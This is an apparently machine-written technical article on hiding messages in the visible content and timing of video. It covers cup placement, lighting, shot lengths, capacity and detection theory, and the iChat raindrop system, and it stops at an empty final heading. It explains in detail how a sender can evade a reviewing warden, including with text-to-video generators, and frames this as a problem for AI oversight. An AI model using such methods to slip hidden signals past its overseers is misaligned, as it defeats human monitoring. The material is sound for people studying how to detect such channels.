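# Semantic covert channels in video: messages carried by scene content and timing

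## What it means to hide a message in visible choices

A semantic covert channel carries a hidden message through choices that every viewer of a video can see, such as where an object stands, what colour the light is, how long a shot lasts, or when a door opens. Viewers don't know that these choices follow a code. This is a form of steganography, which hides the existence of a message, whereas encryption hides only its content. It matters for AI oversight because a person reviewing a generated video may look at every frame and still not learn that some of what it shows was also a signal.

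A one-minute video can carry a hidden message while an ordinary viewer sees only a woman making tea in her kitchen. In this example, the video has 15 shots, each showing a cup left or right of the sink, in warm or cool light, for three or five seconds. Sender and receiver have agreed beforehand that left, warm and short each mean 0, and that right, cool and long each mean 1. A shot with the cup on the right, in warm light, lasting five seconds reads 101. At three bits each, the 15 shots carry 45 bits, enough for nine letters in a five-bit alphabet. The video runs for about a minute if short and long shots are about equally common.

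The nominal figure of 45 bits holds only if every choice is free and both options are equally likely, which is not true of real kitchen scenes. A cup that jumps across the sink at every other cut, or daylight that keeps turning from amber to blue, would look like a continuity error. The usable figure is lower, by an amount that depends on how much ordinary kitchen scenes vary.

### Four carriers

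With object placement, the sender decides where a thing stands, which way it faces or whether it appears. The receiver measures its position against a reference point. A position defined as "left of the sink" survives a crop that would spoil one defined as "in the left half of the frame". Craver, Li and Yu describe a working example in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*. They altered an animated backdrop in iChat, Apple's video-chat program, so that encrypted data replaced the random numbers that normally determine where raindrops fall behind the speaker. The receiver estimated the substituted numbers from the picture.

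A sender can encode a message in a scene's colour palette by choosing the lamp, the time of day or the paint on the wall. The receiver averages the colour over all or part of the frame and compares the result with a threshold. Another of the iChat backdrops carried data in the hues of a row of columns. Because colour varies continuously from warm to cool, the two parties have to use clearly different palettes, or automatic colour correction may push a shot across the threshold.

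To encode a message in shot length, the sender chooses where to cut, and the receiver finds the cuts and counts the frames between them. At 25 frames a second, the short shots in the kitchen example have 75 frames (3 seconds) and the long ones have 125 (5 seconds), so a viewer with a stopwatch could read them. Editing can corrupt the message, because trimming a long shot may flip its bit and removing a shot moves every later bit one position earlier.

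In event timing, the sender chooses when something happens within a shot, like a kettle clicking off or a door opening, and the receiver measures the time from an agreed starting point, such as the last cut. The kitchen code does not use event timing; having a door open either early or late in each shot would raise its nominal total to 60 bits. Events can also mark when the receiver should look for data, as a burst of lightning did every few seconds in the raincloud backdrop of Craver and colleagues.

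### The prisoners and the warden

The standard model of the problem comes from Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories, who presented it in 1983 and published it in 1984. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages, but only through his own agents and only if he can read everything. He agrees partly because he hopes to fool one of them with a forgery. The prisoners accept his terms and look for a way to communicate secretly through the messages he reads. According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), the story was a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was then classified. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Each side had to work out how the other's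 equipment might secretly send additional information.

In the smallest example in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985), the sender holds two secret keys and may encrypt an open message with either. The warden decrypts the result with a public key, gets the same correct text in both cases, and concludes that the message conceals nothing, which is technically true. The receiver works out which key the sender used and so learns one bit. The choice between two equally valid ways of sending the message carries that bit, just as the choice between two equally ordinary places for a cup carries a bit in the kitchen clip.

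Anderson and Petitcolas follow the custom of cryptography and assume that the warden knows the method and lacks only the key. This is a hard test for the kitchen clip, since a warden who knows about cups, lights and shot lengths can write down the same 45 bits as the receiver. The sender can encrypt the message first so that the bits look random, but this works only if innocent kitchen videos also yield roughly random bits. Craver and colleagues likewise argue that a message hidden in a poker or Go player's moves is undetectable only if the player's behaviour was random to begin with.

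*Perfectly Secure Steganography* distinguishes a passive warden, who only observes and analyses what the prisoners send, from an active warden, who adds noise to make their task harder. A reviewer who approves or rejects a finished video is passive. A service that compresses, crops or recuts the video before passing it on acts as an active warden, whatever its reasons, as did the postal censors who moved the hands of watches in shipments. An active warden can rarely distort messages as much as he likes. Anderson and Petitcolas limit the distortion because a warden who ruins innocent messages without evidence might violate the prisoners' rights. A video service has a similar limit because customers want their clips back in recognisable form.

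### Pixels and meaning

For decades, research on hiding data in images concentrated on changes too small to see. A digital picture commonly stores the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and no viewer can tell 200 from 201. A sender can therefore replace the last binary digit of each number with one bit of the message. A high-definition frame has about two million pixels, so at one bit per pixel it would hold about 46,000 times as much hidden data as the whole kitchen clip.

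Bits hidden in this way are fragile. Anderson and Petitcolas call them trivial for an alert third party to detect and remove, and note that almost any filtering changes many of the last digits. Better methods spread each bit over many pixels or place it where a known compression format will keep it. Even with these methods, the warden can change any detail that the sender can change without affecting the picture. An efficient compression program may also discard that detail to save space, since viewers won't miss it.

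When a message is hidden in meaning, by contrast, the warden can see the cup but can't flip its bit without moving it, which changes what the video shows. Anderson and Petitcolas describe a version in which the message is the sequence of places mentioned in a short story. An author can tie the places so closely to the plot that nobody could change them without rewriting the story. The two researchers say the idea may seem more contrived than practical, but offer it as proof that such a scheme can exist.

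Craver (1998) named this kind of channel "supraliminal", meaning above the threshold of perception, in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*. In a supraliminal channel, "information is not hidden from the warden but cannot be modified". Craver wanted it for a narrow purpose, to let prisoners who share no secret set up steganographic communication. *A Supraliminal Channel in a Videoconferencing Application* (Craver, Li and colleagues, 2008) described the same kind of channel by where the message is carried, in the semantic content of the cover, which is the innocent material that contains it.

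The two descriptions differ. The kitchen clip meets the later one because cups and light are content. Whether it also meets the 1998 definition depends on what the warden can do. A warden who can only cut footage cannot move a cup, but one with a video generator perhaps can. Calling a channel "supraliminal" does not show that it is robust, because robustness is part of the word's definition.

### Modifying, selecting and generating

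A sender can obtain a message-bearing video in three ways, which the review *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) calls cover modification, cover selection and cover synthesis.

Modifying means changing an existing video. The change may be invisible, as with pixel digits, or visible, as when an editor cools the light in one shot and trims another. Invisible changes leave statistical traces, and *Approximate Gaussian Mapping for Generative Image Steganography* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites several neural networks that detect them well. Those networks look for disturbed pixel statistics, which a cup does not cause if it really stood on the right during filming. The risk with visible edits is that somebody may find the original video and compare the two.

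In selection, the sender leaves the material unaltered and picks a piece that already carries the message. An archive with a few hundred kitchen shots would probably contain all eight combinations of cup, light and length, and the sender could assemble the clip from those shots. Finding a finished clip that carries the right 45 bits would be hopeless, because there are 2<sup>45</sup> possible messages, about 35 trillion. This is why Xu and colleagues list the need for large image collections and limited capacity among the drawbacks of selection.

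Sending a message by selecting videos may also require information from outside the videos. In *Coverless Video Steganography based on Maximum DC Coefficients* (2020), the sender computes short strings of bits from the data of many existing videos and chooses videos whose strings match pieces of the message. The receiver gets the videos and a list that gives the video, frame and position within the frame for each piece. This list is side information, which the sender must also get past the warden. The strings come from numerical properties of the picture, so a viewer could not read them off the scene. A message sent by selecting unaltered videos is therefore not necessarily carried by their meaning.

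Generating a video means making it from the message. Craver and colleagues describe such a channel as a pair of procedures: one turns a string of bits into an acceptable cover, and the other turns the cover back into bits. In the kitchen example, the second procedure, F, is easy. For a clip x, F(x) is the 45 bits that the receiver reads. The first is harder, since it has to produce a natural-looking clip x with F(x) = y for any wanted string y. *Public Key Steganography* notes that Craver's 1998 scheme assumed this ability. In 2008, *A Supraliminal Channel in a Videoconferencing Application* still called the automatic generation of innocent-looking content a difficult problem. The channel it describes avoids this problem by using computer animations, which are artificial anyway.

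Text-to-video models have changed that. *Demystifying Prompt Stealing Attacks against Synthetic Video* (2026) represents the process as x = f(S), where S is the text prompt and x the whole video. In HunyuanVideo, one of the models it describes, a language model encodes the prompt and a diffusion model produces the frames by removing noise step by step. No camera or room constrains the result. A prompt may specify which side the cup stands on, the colour of the light and when the door opens. The system has to settle whatever the prompt leaves open, because every frame must show something.

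Such a system can also combine all three methods. It can make several versions of a shot and keep one, or alter a shot after making it. If all eight combinations were equally common, even a generator that ignored instructions about the cup would produce the wanted three bits once in eight attempts on average. The reviewer has no original to compare the video with, which Xu and colleagues stress as an advantage for the sender in the case of images.

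Generated video can also carry a message unrelated to its content. *SemVideoSte* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt to set the visible scene and hides the message in the latent values, the compressed numbers from which a decoder computes the frames. In simulation, it hid over 2,200 bits on average and recovered 99.62% of them correctly. That is about fifty times the kitchen's nominal total, but even a complete description of the visible scene would reveal none of the message. The "semantic" in the title refers to transmitting video by its extracted features. Such results are little help in estimating how much a visible object such as the cup can carry.

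### Three claims to test

The literature and the intuition behind the kitchen example suggest that semantic channels carry little information and survive re-encoding, and that human reviewers do not recognise them. These claims are separate, and a given channel may fit only some of them.

Such channels are usually considered low-capacity. *Supraliminal Audio Steganography* (2009) states that their embedding rate is often very low, which makes them unsuitable for much beyond exchanging public keys. The kitchen clip, at 45 bits a minute, is an example. Yet the same paper proposes a high-bitrate channel in audio files, and Craver and colleagues report hundreds of bits per second from their animated backdrops. Capacity depends largely on what counts as meaning. Viewers can see a raindrop but don't care where it falls, and a backdrop has room for a great many of them. Because viewers don't care,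 a warden could also move the raindrops without anybody complaining, so the extra capacity may reduce the protection that meaning was supposed to give.

The message should survive re-encoding (compressing, resizing or converting the video) because the visible content stays the same, so the cup should stay on its side of the sink. The same reasoning does not apply to regeneration, in which a model makes a new video from a description or a noised copy of the old one. If the description reads "a woman makes tea in a kitchen", the cup may end up anywhere.

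The claim about reviewers has the least support in the definitions, since Craver's warden is assumed to see the information. Craver and colleagues argue that a warden cannot tell properly encrypted data from the output of a good random number generator. Their argument concerns statistical tests and covers only content that was already random. A person watching the kitchen clip faces a different task. She may notice that the cup has moved and attribute it to careless editing, or she may suspect a code but be unable to read it. Only experiments with viewers can show how often either happens.

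## What information theory says about capacity and detection

Correcting the kitchen clip's nominal 45 bits for the habits of honest film-makers takes a measure from Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a choice, given how often each option occurs. For options with probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is

H = −(p<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>1</sub> + p<sub>2</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>2</sub> + …)

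Two equally common options give exactly 1 bit. If honest makers of kitchen videos put the cup on the left in 70 per cent of shots and on the right in 30 per cent, the formula gives 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bit.

A sender could put the cup on the right half the time and send a full bit with each placement, but a warden could notice that the cup was on the right too often. If the sender matches the frequencies in honest clips, 70% left and 30% right, each placement can carry at most 0.88 bit. A sender can get close to this limit by running a compression program in reverse. A program designed for honest kitchen clips would compress 100 cup positions into about 88 bits. Given 88 bits of encrypted message, its decompressor would produce about 100 positions, with about 70 on the left. The receiver recovers the encrypted message by compressing those positions with the same program.

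Choices carry less information when they depend on each other. Suppose that the cup changes sides at one cut in 20, the light changes at one cut in 50, and 70 per cent of shots are short, whatever came before. The first cup position carries 1 bit, but each later one carries only 0.29, because the receiver can nearly always guess it. Over 15 shots the cup carries 5 bits instead of 15, the light 3 and the shot lengths 13, so the clip's capacity falls from 45 bits to about 21. The frequencies are guesses, but they show why shot length carries the most information of the three. In a real kitchen, the cup's position and the daylight rarely change between shots, whereas an editor can vary the length of each shot.

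### How much a shot length can carry

Real films use a continuous range of shot lengths, unlike the kitchen code, which uses two. Barry Salt, who began the statistical study of film style in the 1970s, argues on the film-measurement website Cinemetrics that shot lengths roughly follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. This pattern arises when many independent factors multiply together. Salt suggests that in a film these may include how an actor moves, how long the lines are and how the other actors react.

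Two numbers describe such a distribution: the median m and the spread sigma, which is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. With a median of 3 seconds and a sigma of 0.7, about two-thirds of shots last between 1.5 and 6 seconds. If the receiver reads each length to the nearest half second (Δ = 0.5), the entropy per shot is approximately

H ≈ log<sub>2</sub>(m × sigma × √(2πe) / Δ) = log<sub>2</sub>(17.4) ≈ 4.1 bits

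The sender effectively has 17 equally likely shot lengths to choose from. A few long shots raise the average length above the median, to 3.8 seconds, so a minute holds 15.7 shots and about 64 bits. If the receiver counts single frames at 25 a second, capacity rises to 7.8 bits a shot, but trimming one frame would then corrupt the message.

Published measurements are close to these illustrative values. In *The lognormal distribution is not an appropriate parametric model*, Redfern analysed 134 mostly American films released between 1935 and 2005. The seven from 2005 have medians between 2.3 and 4.3 seconds and sigmas between 0.65 and 0.84. Salt puts the usual sigma at around 0.8, which at a 3-second median would give 63 bits a minute instead of 64. The table applies the formula to three of Redfern's 2005 films and one from 1945, using the geometric mean (the average taken on the logarithmic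 scale) instead of the median.

| Film | Geometric mean | Sigma | Average shot | Bits per shot | Bits per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 3.0 s | 0.70 | 3.8 s | 4.1 | 64 |
| *The Longest Yard* (2005) | 2.5 s | 0.65 | 3.1 s | 3.7 | 72 |
| *King Kong* (2005) | 2.7 s | 0.66 | 3.4 s | 3.9 | 68 |
| *Walk the Line* (2005) | 4.6 s | 0.70 | 6.0 s | 4.7 | 48 |
| *Brief Encounter* (1945) | 9.8 s | 0.89 | 14.6 s | 6.2 | 25 |

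A slow film carries more per shot, because long shots vary over a wider range, but far less per minute.

Salt and Redfern disagree about how well the lognormal curve fits the shot lengths in films. Salt considers the fit good for about half of all films with an average shot length under 20 seconds. Redfern tested the curve on 134 films and rejected it for 125. Some have more very short shots than the curve predicts, some have extremely long takes, and the logarithms of the shot lengths in *The Apartment* have two peaks instead of one. Salt replies that such tests are misapplied, because a film's shots are the whole population, not a sample from a larger one.

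The dispute hardly matters for capacity. Among distributions with a given mean and spread of log shot length, the lognormal has the highest entropy. If Redfern is right, then real films carry somewhat less than the table shows, and its figures are upper bounds for lengths read to the half second. The dispute matters more for detection, because a sender who draws shot lengths from a lognormal curve will produce films that differ from most real ones. Redfern (2020) reports that automated editing systems commonly use that curve.

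Neighbouring shots also tend to have similar lengths. Cutting, DeLong and Nothelfer found in *Attention and the Evolution of Hollywood Film* (2010) that this correlation increased between 1935 and 2005 in a sample of 150 films. In *Temporal fractals in movies and mind* (2018), Cutting, DeLong and Brunick studied 295 films and found that, since about 1960, the correlations have extended over more and more shots, so the length of one shot now helps a little in predicting the lengths of shots much later. The loss of capacity may be small. If the logarithms of neighbouring lengths had a correlation of 0.3, each shot would carry only 0.07 bit less.

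A shot's length also depends on what it shows. Cutting and Armstrong (2016), in *Facial expression, size, and clutter*, measured the length and scale of about 31,000 shots in 24 films, dividing scale into seven steps from extreme long shot to extreme close-up. In the films from 2000 and 2010, the average length fell from about 4.5 seconds at the widest scale to about 2.5 at the closest. The trend is clear across 12,500 shots, but the correlation is only about −0.08, and a sender who used both length and scale to carry a message would lose less than a hundredth of a bit per shot.

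Medium shots, the middle of the seven steps in shot scale, make up 35 per cent of the films' shots, while extreme close-ups make up 1 per cent. With these uneven shares, scale carries about 2.3 bits per shot, compared with 2.8 if all seven steps were equally common. At the illustrative values, a sender who varied both scale and shot length could therefore encode over 6 bits per shot, less whatever the story dictates.

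### What the rates amount to

Computer security has an official yardstick for rates like these. The US Department of Defense's criteria for trusted computer systems, known as the Orange Book, appeared in August 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985, as the National Computer Security Center records in *The Rainbow Books*. One chapter, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, deals with programs that leak information in violation of a system's security policy. It sets three thresholds:

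- Above 100 bits per second, a covert channel counts as "high" bandwidth, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate.
- Below 1 bit per second, a channel is acceptable in most settings.
- Above 1 bit in ten seconds, the system should be able to audit the channel's use wherever possible.

The illustrative shot-length code carries 1.07 bits per second, just over the middle threshold. The kitchen clip carries a nominal 0.75 bits per second (45 a minute), or 0.35 (21 a minute) after correction. Both rates are below the middle threshold but above the level for auditing. Of the channels described so far, only the animated iChat backdrops, at hundreds of bits per second, would count as high. Ordinary choices of content and timing are therefore slow channels even by 1980s standards.

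The Orange Book tolerated slow channels partly because removing them made computers slower for legitimate users. Its authors had in mind systems full of classified files, where the rate determines how much leaks in a given time. At 64 bits a minute, a one-megabyte file would take 87 days of continuous video. A short instruction is another matter:

- One bit can answer a question that both parties already know, such as whether to go ahead.
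- Ten bits can pick one of 1,024 entries in an agreed list, or a day within the next 2.8 years.
- Sixty-four bits can spell 12 letters in a five-bit alphabet. They can also give any square metre of the Earth's surface (49 bits) and an hour within the next 3.7 years (15 bits).

The shorter the message, the more its meaning depends on the codebook. The parties can send "go ahead" in one bit only because they settled everything else beforehand. That agreement is side information, which they must have shared through some other channel.

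### Finding a clip that already carries the message

A sender who can't control a scene directly can keep making clips until one happens to carry the right bits. This is called rejection sampling, and Hopper, von Ahn and Langford showed in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2009) that it can also be secure. They start from the advice in another US government manual, the "Light Pink Book", to limit covert channels and audit their use. They then ask whether an auditor could detect such use.

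In one method, the sender and receiver share a secret key for a function that turns any video, or any list of its visible features, into a short string of bits. The strings look random to anyone without the key. The sender draws one ordinary video after another, computes the string for each, and sends the first video whose string matches the message. The receiver recovers the message by computing the same string from the video.

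About half of all ordinary videos match a one-bit message, and about one in 2<sup>b</sup> matches a b-bit message. The sender therefore needs about 2<sup>b</sup> attempts on average: two for 1 bit, about a thousand for 10 bits and about a million for 20. Because the sender may need more, Hopper and colleagues allow up to b × 2<sup>b</sup> attempts. For 10 bits, that is 10,240 clips, and the chance that none of them matches is below 1 in 20,000.

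The sender has to generate far fewer shots if it selects shot by shot. To send 10 bits, it generates candidates for the first shot until one carries the first bit, which takes two attempts on average, and then does the same for each later bit. Ten bits in ten shots take about 20 attempts, and the other five shots of a 15-shot clip need one each. The total is about 25 shots, compared with more than 15,000 when the sender selects among finished clips. In general, sending b bits spread evenly over k shots takes about k × 2<sup>b/k</sup> attempts, because the attempts for each shot add instead of multiplying.

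Selection of this kind needs a source that can offer several continuations of the same beginning. Hopper and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of a channel, in which the probability of each item depends on everything sent before it. A system that extends a video one shot at a time could supply such continuations. A sender who uses a model that generates the whole clip in one pass, or an archive of finished clips, is left with the less efficient method.

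The scene must also vary enough. If the cup never moves, repeated attempts will never produce a shot with the cup elsewhere. The limit that Hopper and colleagues prove uses min-entropy, which depends only on the probability of the most likely outcome. A 70/30 choice has a min-entropy of log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.7), or 0.51 bit, compared with an ordinary entropy of 0.88 bit. In the kitchen with linked choices, the most likely clip is one in which the cup and light never change and every shot is short. This clip occurs about once in 2,300 honest clips, so the min-entropy is 11 bits, compared with an entropy of 21 bits.

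The proof depends on how often that favourite clip appears. If a sender hides 12 bits in each clip, there are 4,096 possible messages, and each needs its own clips. For at least one message, the favourite can appear at most one time in 4,096. A warden who chose the messages and saw enough clips would notice the shortfall. Hopper and colleagues mention a scheme by Van Le and Kurosawa that sometimes does better by using detailed knowledge of the channel, as the reversed compression program does.

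Another theorem of Hopper and colleagues shows that a sender who can only sample from the channel, and knows nothing else about it, must draw roughly 2<sup>b</sup> samples to send an item that carries b bits. The proof uses a channel in which every honest item obeys a hidden rule too complex to work out from the t samples that the sender has drawn. An invented item would almost certainly break the rule, and a warden who has drawn a few more samples would notice. The sender must therefore reuse one of the t items, and a choice among t items carries at most log<sub>2</sub> t bits. Dedić and colleagues independently proved a similar limit. Hopper and colleagues say it is weaker than their own by a constant factor of about 2.4 in bits per sample, but covers a broader class of systems.

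These limits apply to methods that must work on every channel. Kitchen scenes follow no such hidden rule, and a sender with a text-to-video model can ask once for a cup on the right instead of generating several clips until one has it there. However, the result is no longer guaranteed to be a true sample from the channel. A clip made to order may differ in other ways from one in which the cup happened to land on the right. For instance, the prompt might make the cup larger or bring it closer to the centre.

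### What counts as undetectable

In 1998 Christian Cachin proposed measuring the security of a hidden message by the relative entropy between honest covers and message-bearing ones. If honest makers produce a video x with probability P(x) and the sender produces it with probability Q(x), the relative entropy is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log<sub>2</sub>(P(x)/Q(x))

The relative entropy D is the average weight of evidence, in bits, that an ordinary video provides against its containing a hidden message. If D is zero, videos with and without hidden messages are statistically identical and the system is perfectly secure. If D is small, every test is unreliable, whatever the warden's computing power. Hopper and colleagues object that this line of work requires arbitrarily long shared secrets and relies on an oversimplified model of ordinary communication. Cachin's own construction assumes that ordinary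 items are equally likely to come in any order, which is not true of film because shot lengths are correlated.

Hopper and colleagues define security through a game. The warden knows the method, the history of the communication and how often each honest item occurs. She submits messages of her choice to a closed system, which returns either videos that carry those messages or honest videos of the same length. Which kind it returns is fixed at the start, and she has to work out which she is getting. Her advantage is the difference between how often she flags message-bearing videos and how often she flags honest ones. A warden who flags 30 per cent of message-bearing videos and 29 per cent of honest ones has an advantage of 0.01. The method is secure if no warden with limited computing time can get more than a negligible advantage.

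The definition is strict because it lets the warden choose the prisoners' messages, which no real warden can do. It is weaker than Cachin's in one respect, because a warden with unlimited time could try every key. Hopper and colleagues prove that secure steganography in their sense is possible exactly when the sender can sample from the channel and one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist, and ordinary encryption also depends on them.

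Both definitions cover timing as well as content. Hopper and colleagues note that the items sent may be actions or moments in time, such as an extra half-second pause between the words of a speech. Holding a shot for an extra half second also counts.

### A test on repeated choices

Suppose honest makers put the cup on the left 70 per cent of the time, independently in each shot, and the sender uses both sides equally often. A warden who knows both habits can score every shot. A cup on the left is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as likely from an honest maker, which gives 0.49 bit of evidence for honesty, while a cup on the right is 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 times as likely from the sender, which gives 0.74 bit for a message. In honest videos the average score is 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.3 × 0.74, or about 0.12 bit per shot in favour of honesty. This average is Cachin's D for a single choice.

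The scores add up over successive choices. If the warden keeps her false-alarm rate fixed, then by Stein's lemma the share of senders she misses shrinks roughly as 2<sup>−0.12n</sup> after n choices. That share falls to about 1 per cent at n = 56, which is just under four kitchen clips with one cup position per shot.

The formula does not show the rate of false alarms. With 56 choices, a threshold that misses 1 per cent of senders also flags about one honest maker in five. To keep both error rates at 1 per cent, the warden needs about 125 choices, or between eight and nine clips. Even then, if one maker in a thousand is a sender, she will accuse about ten honest makers for each sender she catches.

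She may also not know which feature to count. If she checks a thousand features, each with a 1 per cent error rate, she can expect about ten false alarms from every honest maker. With a stricter threshold and about 250 choices instead of 125, she can keep the chance of any false alarm across all thousand features near 1 per cent. She therefore needs only about twice as much video when she doesn't know the code, provided that the right feature is on her list and she knows how honest makers treat it. This kind of test can show that something is odd about the cups, but not what the message says.

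The 0.12 bit that the sender leaks is the difference between a full bit and the honest entropy of 0.88 bit. The same subtraction gives the leak for any sender who treats choices as equally likely and independent when they are not. The kitchen code sends 45 bits through choices whose honest entropy is about 21 bits once the links between them are included, so an honest clip provides on average 24 bits of evidence that it did not come from this sender. That is more than enough for the warden to decide from one clip. A viewer may put the jumping cup down to careless editing, but a warden who counts how often such jumps occur will find it extremely unlikely in an honest clip.

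Subtler mistakes take longer to detect. If a sender matches the distribution of shot lengths perfectly but ignores a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring shots, each shot leaks 0.07 bit, and the warden's miss rate falls to roughly 1 per cent after about 98 shots, or six minutes of video. Matching a single summary figure, such as the median, isn't enough either. In a note for Cinemetrics, Salt (2012) compares *The Lights of New York* (1928) with *The New World* (2005). Both have a median shot length of 5.1 seconds, but the first has 12 shots longer than 50 seconds and the second has one.

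### Senders who match the honest distribution

If the sender's videos have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, every score is zero. A cup on the right is then as likely to come from an honest maker as from the sender, and so is any combination of features across any number of clips. The warden learns nothing about whether the videos come from the sender, however many she collects and however much computing power she has.

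Hopper and colleagues' simplest system shows how a video can carry a message without changing the distribution of shots. A secret function assigns each shot a bit. The sender draws a shot as an honest sender would and sends it if its bit matches the message bit. Otherwise the sender draws a second shot and sends that one whether or not it matches. Suppose that a certain shot turns up in 4 per cent of honest draws. The function gives it the wanted bit half the time, so the sender accepts it as a first draw in 2 per cent of cases. The sender also rejects half of all first draws, and 4 per cent of the second draws are this shot, which adds another 2 per cent. The total is 4 per cent, the same as in honest draws.

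The trade-off is lower reliability, because each shot carries the right bit only about three-quarters of the time. The sender therefore repeats each bit over many shots, and the receiver takes a majority vote. Hopper and colleagues' formula guarantees an error rate below 1 per cent with 37 shots per bit, if the shots vary enough. Their faster method, which searches until it finds a match, avoids most of this repetition.

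In these systems, the secret function must look random to the warden. The parties must also not apply it twice in the same state, so they keep a synchronised counter or derive a fresh starting value from material they have already sent. The hardest requirement is the source of honest samples, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of all their constructions, because their proofs hold only for a perfect source that gives independent draws and can be rewound to an earlier moment. A person asked to film "another ordinary shot" will remember the last one and avoid repeating it, so the shots are not independent, and a real warden could use that to detect the channel.

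A video generator comes closer to the ideal because it can restart from the same point as often as the sender likes. If the warden expects generated videos, the generator's output is by definition the honest distribution. But the theorems assume she has only the videos and knowledge of the channel, and she may also have other evidence, such as the prompt or a second run of the same model. If the videos are presented as camera footage, the sender has to match what cameras record, and any pattern peculiar to the generator is evidence against the sender even when a clip carries no message.

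The honest distribution also covers whole sequences of clips. If honest makers post one tea video a month and a sender posts three a day, the posting rate can expose the sender even when each clip is ordinary.

### The square-root law

Most senders have an imperfect model of honest videos. Andrew Ker showed in 2007 that the amount such a sender can safely hide from a passive warden grows only with the square root of the amount of cover material, so a sender with 100 times as much video can hide about ten times as much. A related law covers active wardens.

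The kitchen example shows where the square root comes from. A cautious sender may use only a fraction r of the N cup positions for the message, picked with a secret key, and place the rest by habit. The cup goes on the left 50 per cent of the time in the used positions and 70 per cent of the time in the others, so the overall share on the left falls from 70 per cent by 20r percentage points. The evidence available to a detector grows with the square of this shift. For small r it is about 0.14r<sup>2</sup> bits per choice, or 0.14r<sup>2</sup>N bits in total. The message has rN bits. To keep the total evidence constant as N grows, the sender must shrink r in proportion to 1/√N, so the length of the message grows in proportion to √N.

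If the total evidence is held to 0.1 bit, the warden's advantage can't exceed 19 percentage points. Under that limit, the sender can hide about 9 bits in 100 choices, 85 in 10,000 and 850 in a million. A sender who knows the honest frequencies exactly could hide 8,800 bits in 10,000 choices instead of 85, and give the warden no evidence.

The law describes the long run, and a sender with an imperfect model can go undetected for some time. Suppose the sender believes that cups appear on the left in 68 per cent of honest shots, when the true figure is 70 per cent, and places cups at the 68 per cent rate throughout. The leak is 0.0013 bit per choice, and the warden needs about 5,000 choices before her chance of missing the channel falls to 1 per cent. By then the sender has transmitted about 4,500 bits. An error of two percentage points is therefore nearly harmless in a single one-minute clip,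 but dangerous for someone who posts hundreds of clips and whose viewers keep them all.

These calculations also assume that the warden has a perfect model of honest videos, which she is unlikely to have. If she estimates the honest share of cups on the left from 200 shots, her estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is larger than the sender's mistake. To model shot lengths, she would need to know what kind of film she is watching. *Sequences in popular cinema generate inconsistent event segmentation* gives average shots of 4.1 seconds in action films, 5.5 in comedies and 6.7 in dramas, with longer shots at the beginnings and ends of scenes. Some honest films also mix long and short shots unusually unevenly. Salt measures this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of a film's shot lengths by their average. The sound films in the Cinemetrics database average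 1.14 on this measure, but he lists 20 that exceed 1.9, so a warden who flagged every film above that level would wrongly flag films such as *Citizen Kane*.

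## Laboratory systems that hide data in video content

If the material is random from the start, a sender does not have to imitate honest film-makers. Craver and colleagues found such material in iChat's animated backdrops in 2008, and other researchers have since built many systems that write data into video content or read it out. Their papers often use the word "semantic", but only some of the systems resemble the kitchen clip. How closely a system resembles it depends on whether a viewer can see the feature that carries the message and on what the receiver needs besides the video. It also matters whether anyone watched and judged the result, because otherwise the claim that reviewers would notice nothing is untested.

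### Rain made of ciphertext

Craver and colleagues hid encrypted data in the animated backdrops that iChat users could display in place of the room behind them. An animation of rain normally places its drops using a pseudo-random number generator, a program that expands a short starting value into a long run of random-looking numbers. The researchers replaced the generator with a patch that fetched its numbers from an outside server, which they set to deliver ciphertext, the scrambled output of an encryption program. The receiver's software estimated the ciphertext from the raindrops, or from the hues of columns in a second backdrop, and anyone with the key could then decrypt it.

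Each frame carried a fixed number of bits, commonly fewer than 100, for a total of hundreds of bits per second. If the software can distinguish 1,024 places where a drop might land, one drop carries 10 bits and ten drops carry 100. At 300 bits per second, a minute of rain carries 18,000 bits, 400 times the kitchen clip's nominal 45. The rain's usable capacity equals its nominal capacity because the drops were equally likely to land anywhere before the sender chose their positions.

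*A Supraliminal Channel in a Videoconferencing Application* describes supraliminal channels as low-bitrate but presents the backdrop as a high-bitrate one. The backdrop can carry more data because its details depend little on one another. A cup's position in one shot nearly determines its position in the next, whereas a new raindrop can appear anywhere, regardless of where the last one fell. A written description of the call, however, would record only that it was raining. The backdrop shows that visible features can carry a great deal of data when they are decoration, but it gives no reason to expect similar rates from objects that have a part in the story.

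The randomness also restricts the sender, whose bits must all look like fair coin tosses because a warden can run the receiver's software and test the output. The sender therefore can't mark the start of a message with a fixed signal, or openly use an error-correcting code, whose regular structure the warden would detect. For parties who already share a key, Craver and colleagues propose sending the message first and marking its location afterwards. The sender transmits the encrypted message, with any error correction hidden by the encryption, and later sends a short "beacon", a block that looks random to everyone except the receiver, who has calculated it in advance. The beacon contains an encrypted pointer to the message's location and length, which the receiver uses to find the message in a saved copy of the transmission. The warden can delay only a short stretch of the call while deciding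 what to damage, so by the time the beacon passes, it is too late to damage the message. Communicating despite a warden who adds errors is much harder for parties without a shared key.

Craver and colleagues point out that the system is hard to detect only if the original generator was cryptographically strong. If it was weak, a warden might work out its internal state from a few seconds of rain that carries no message, predict the drops that follow, and detect rain made of ciphertext because it would not match the prediction.

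A viewer can see the drops and the column colours. The receiver needs a key and software for the particular animation, but no separate list for each message. The kitchen clip would need the same properties. Craver and colleagues argue that the channel is robust because its carriers are plainly visible, but they report no measurements of how compression affects it and no test in which people watched altered and unaltered backdrops.

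### Bits computed from existing videos

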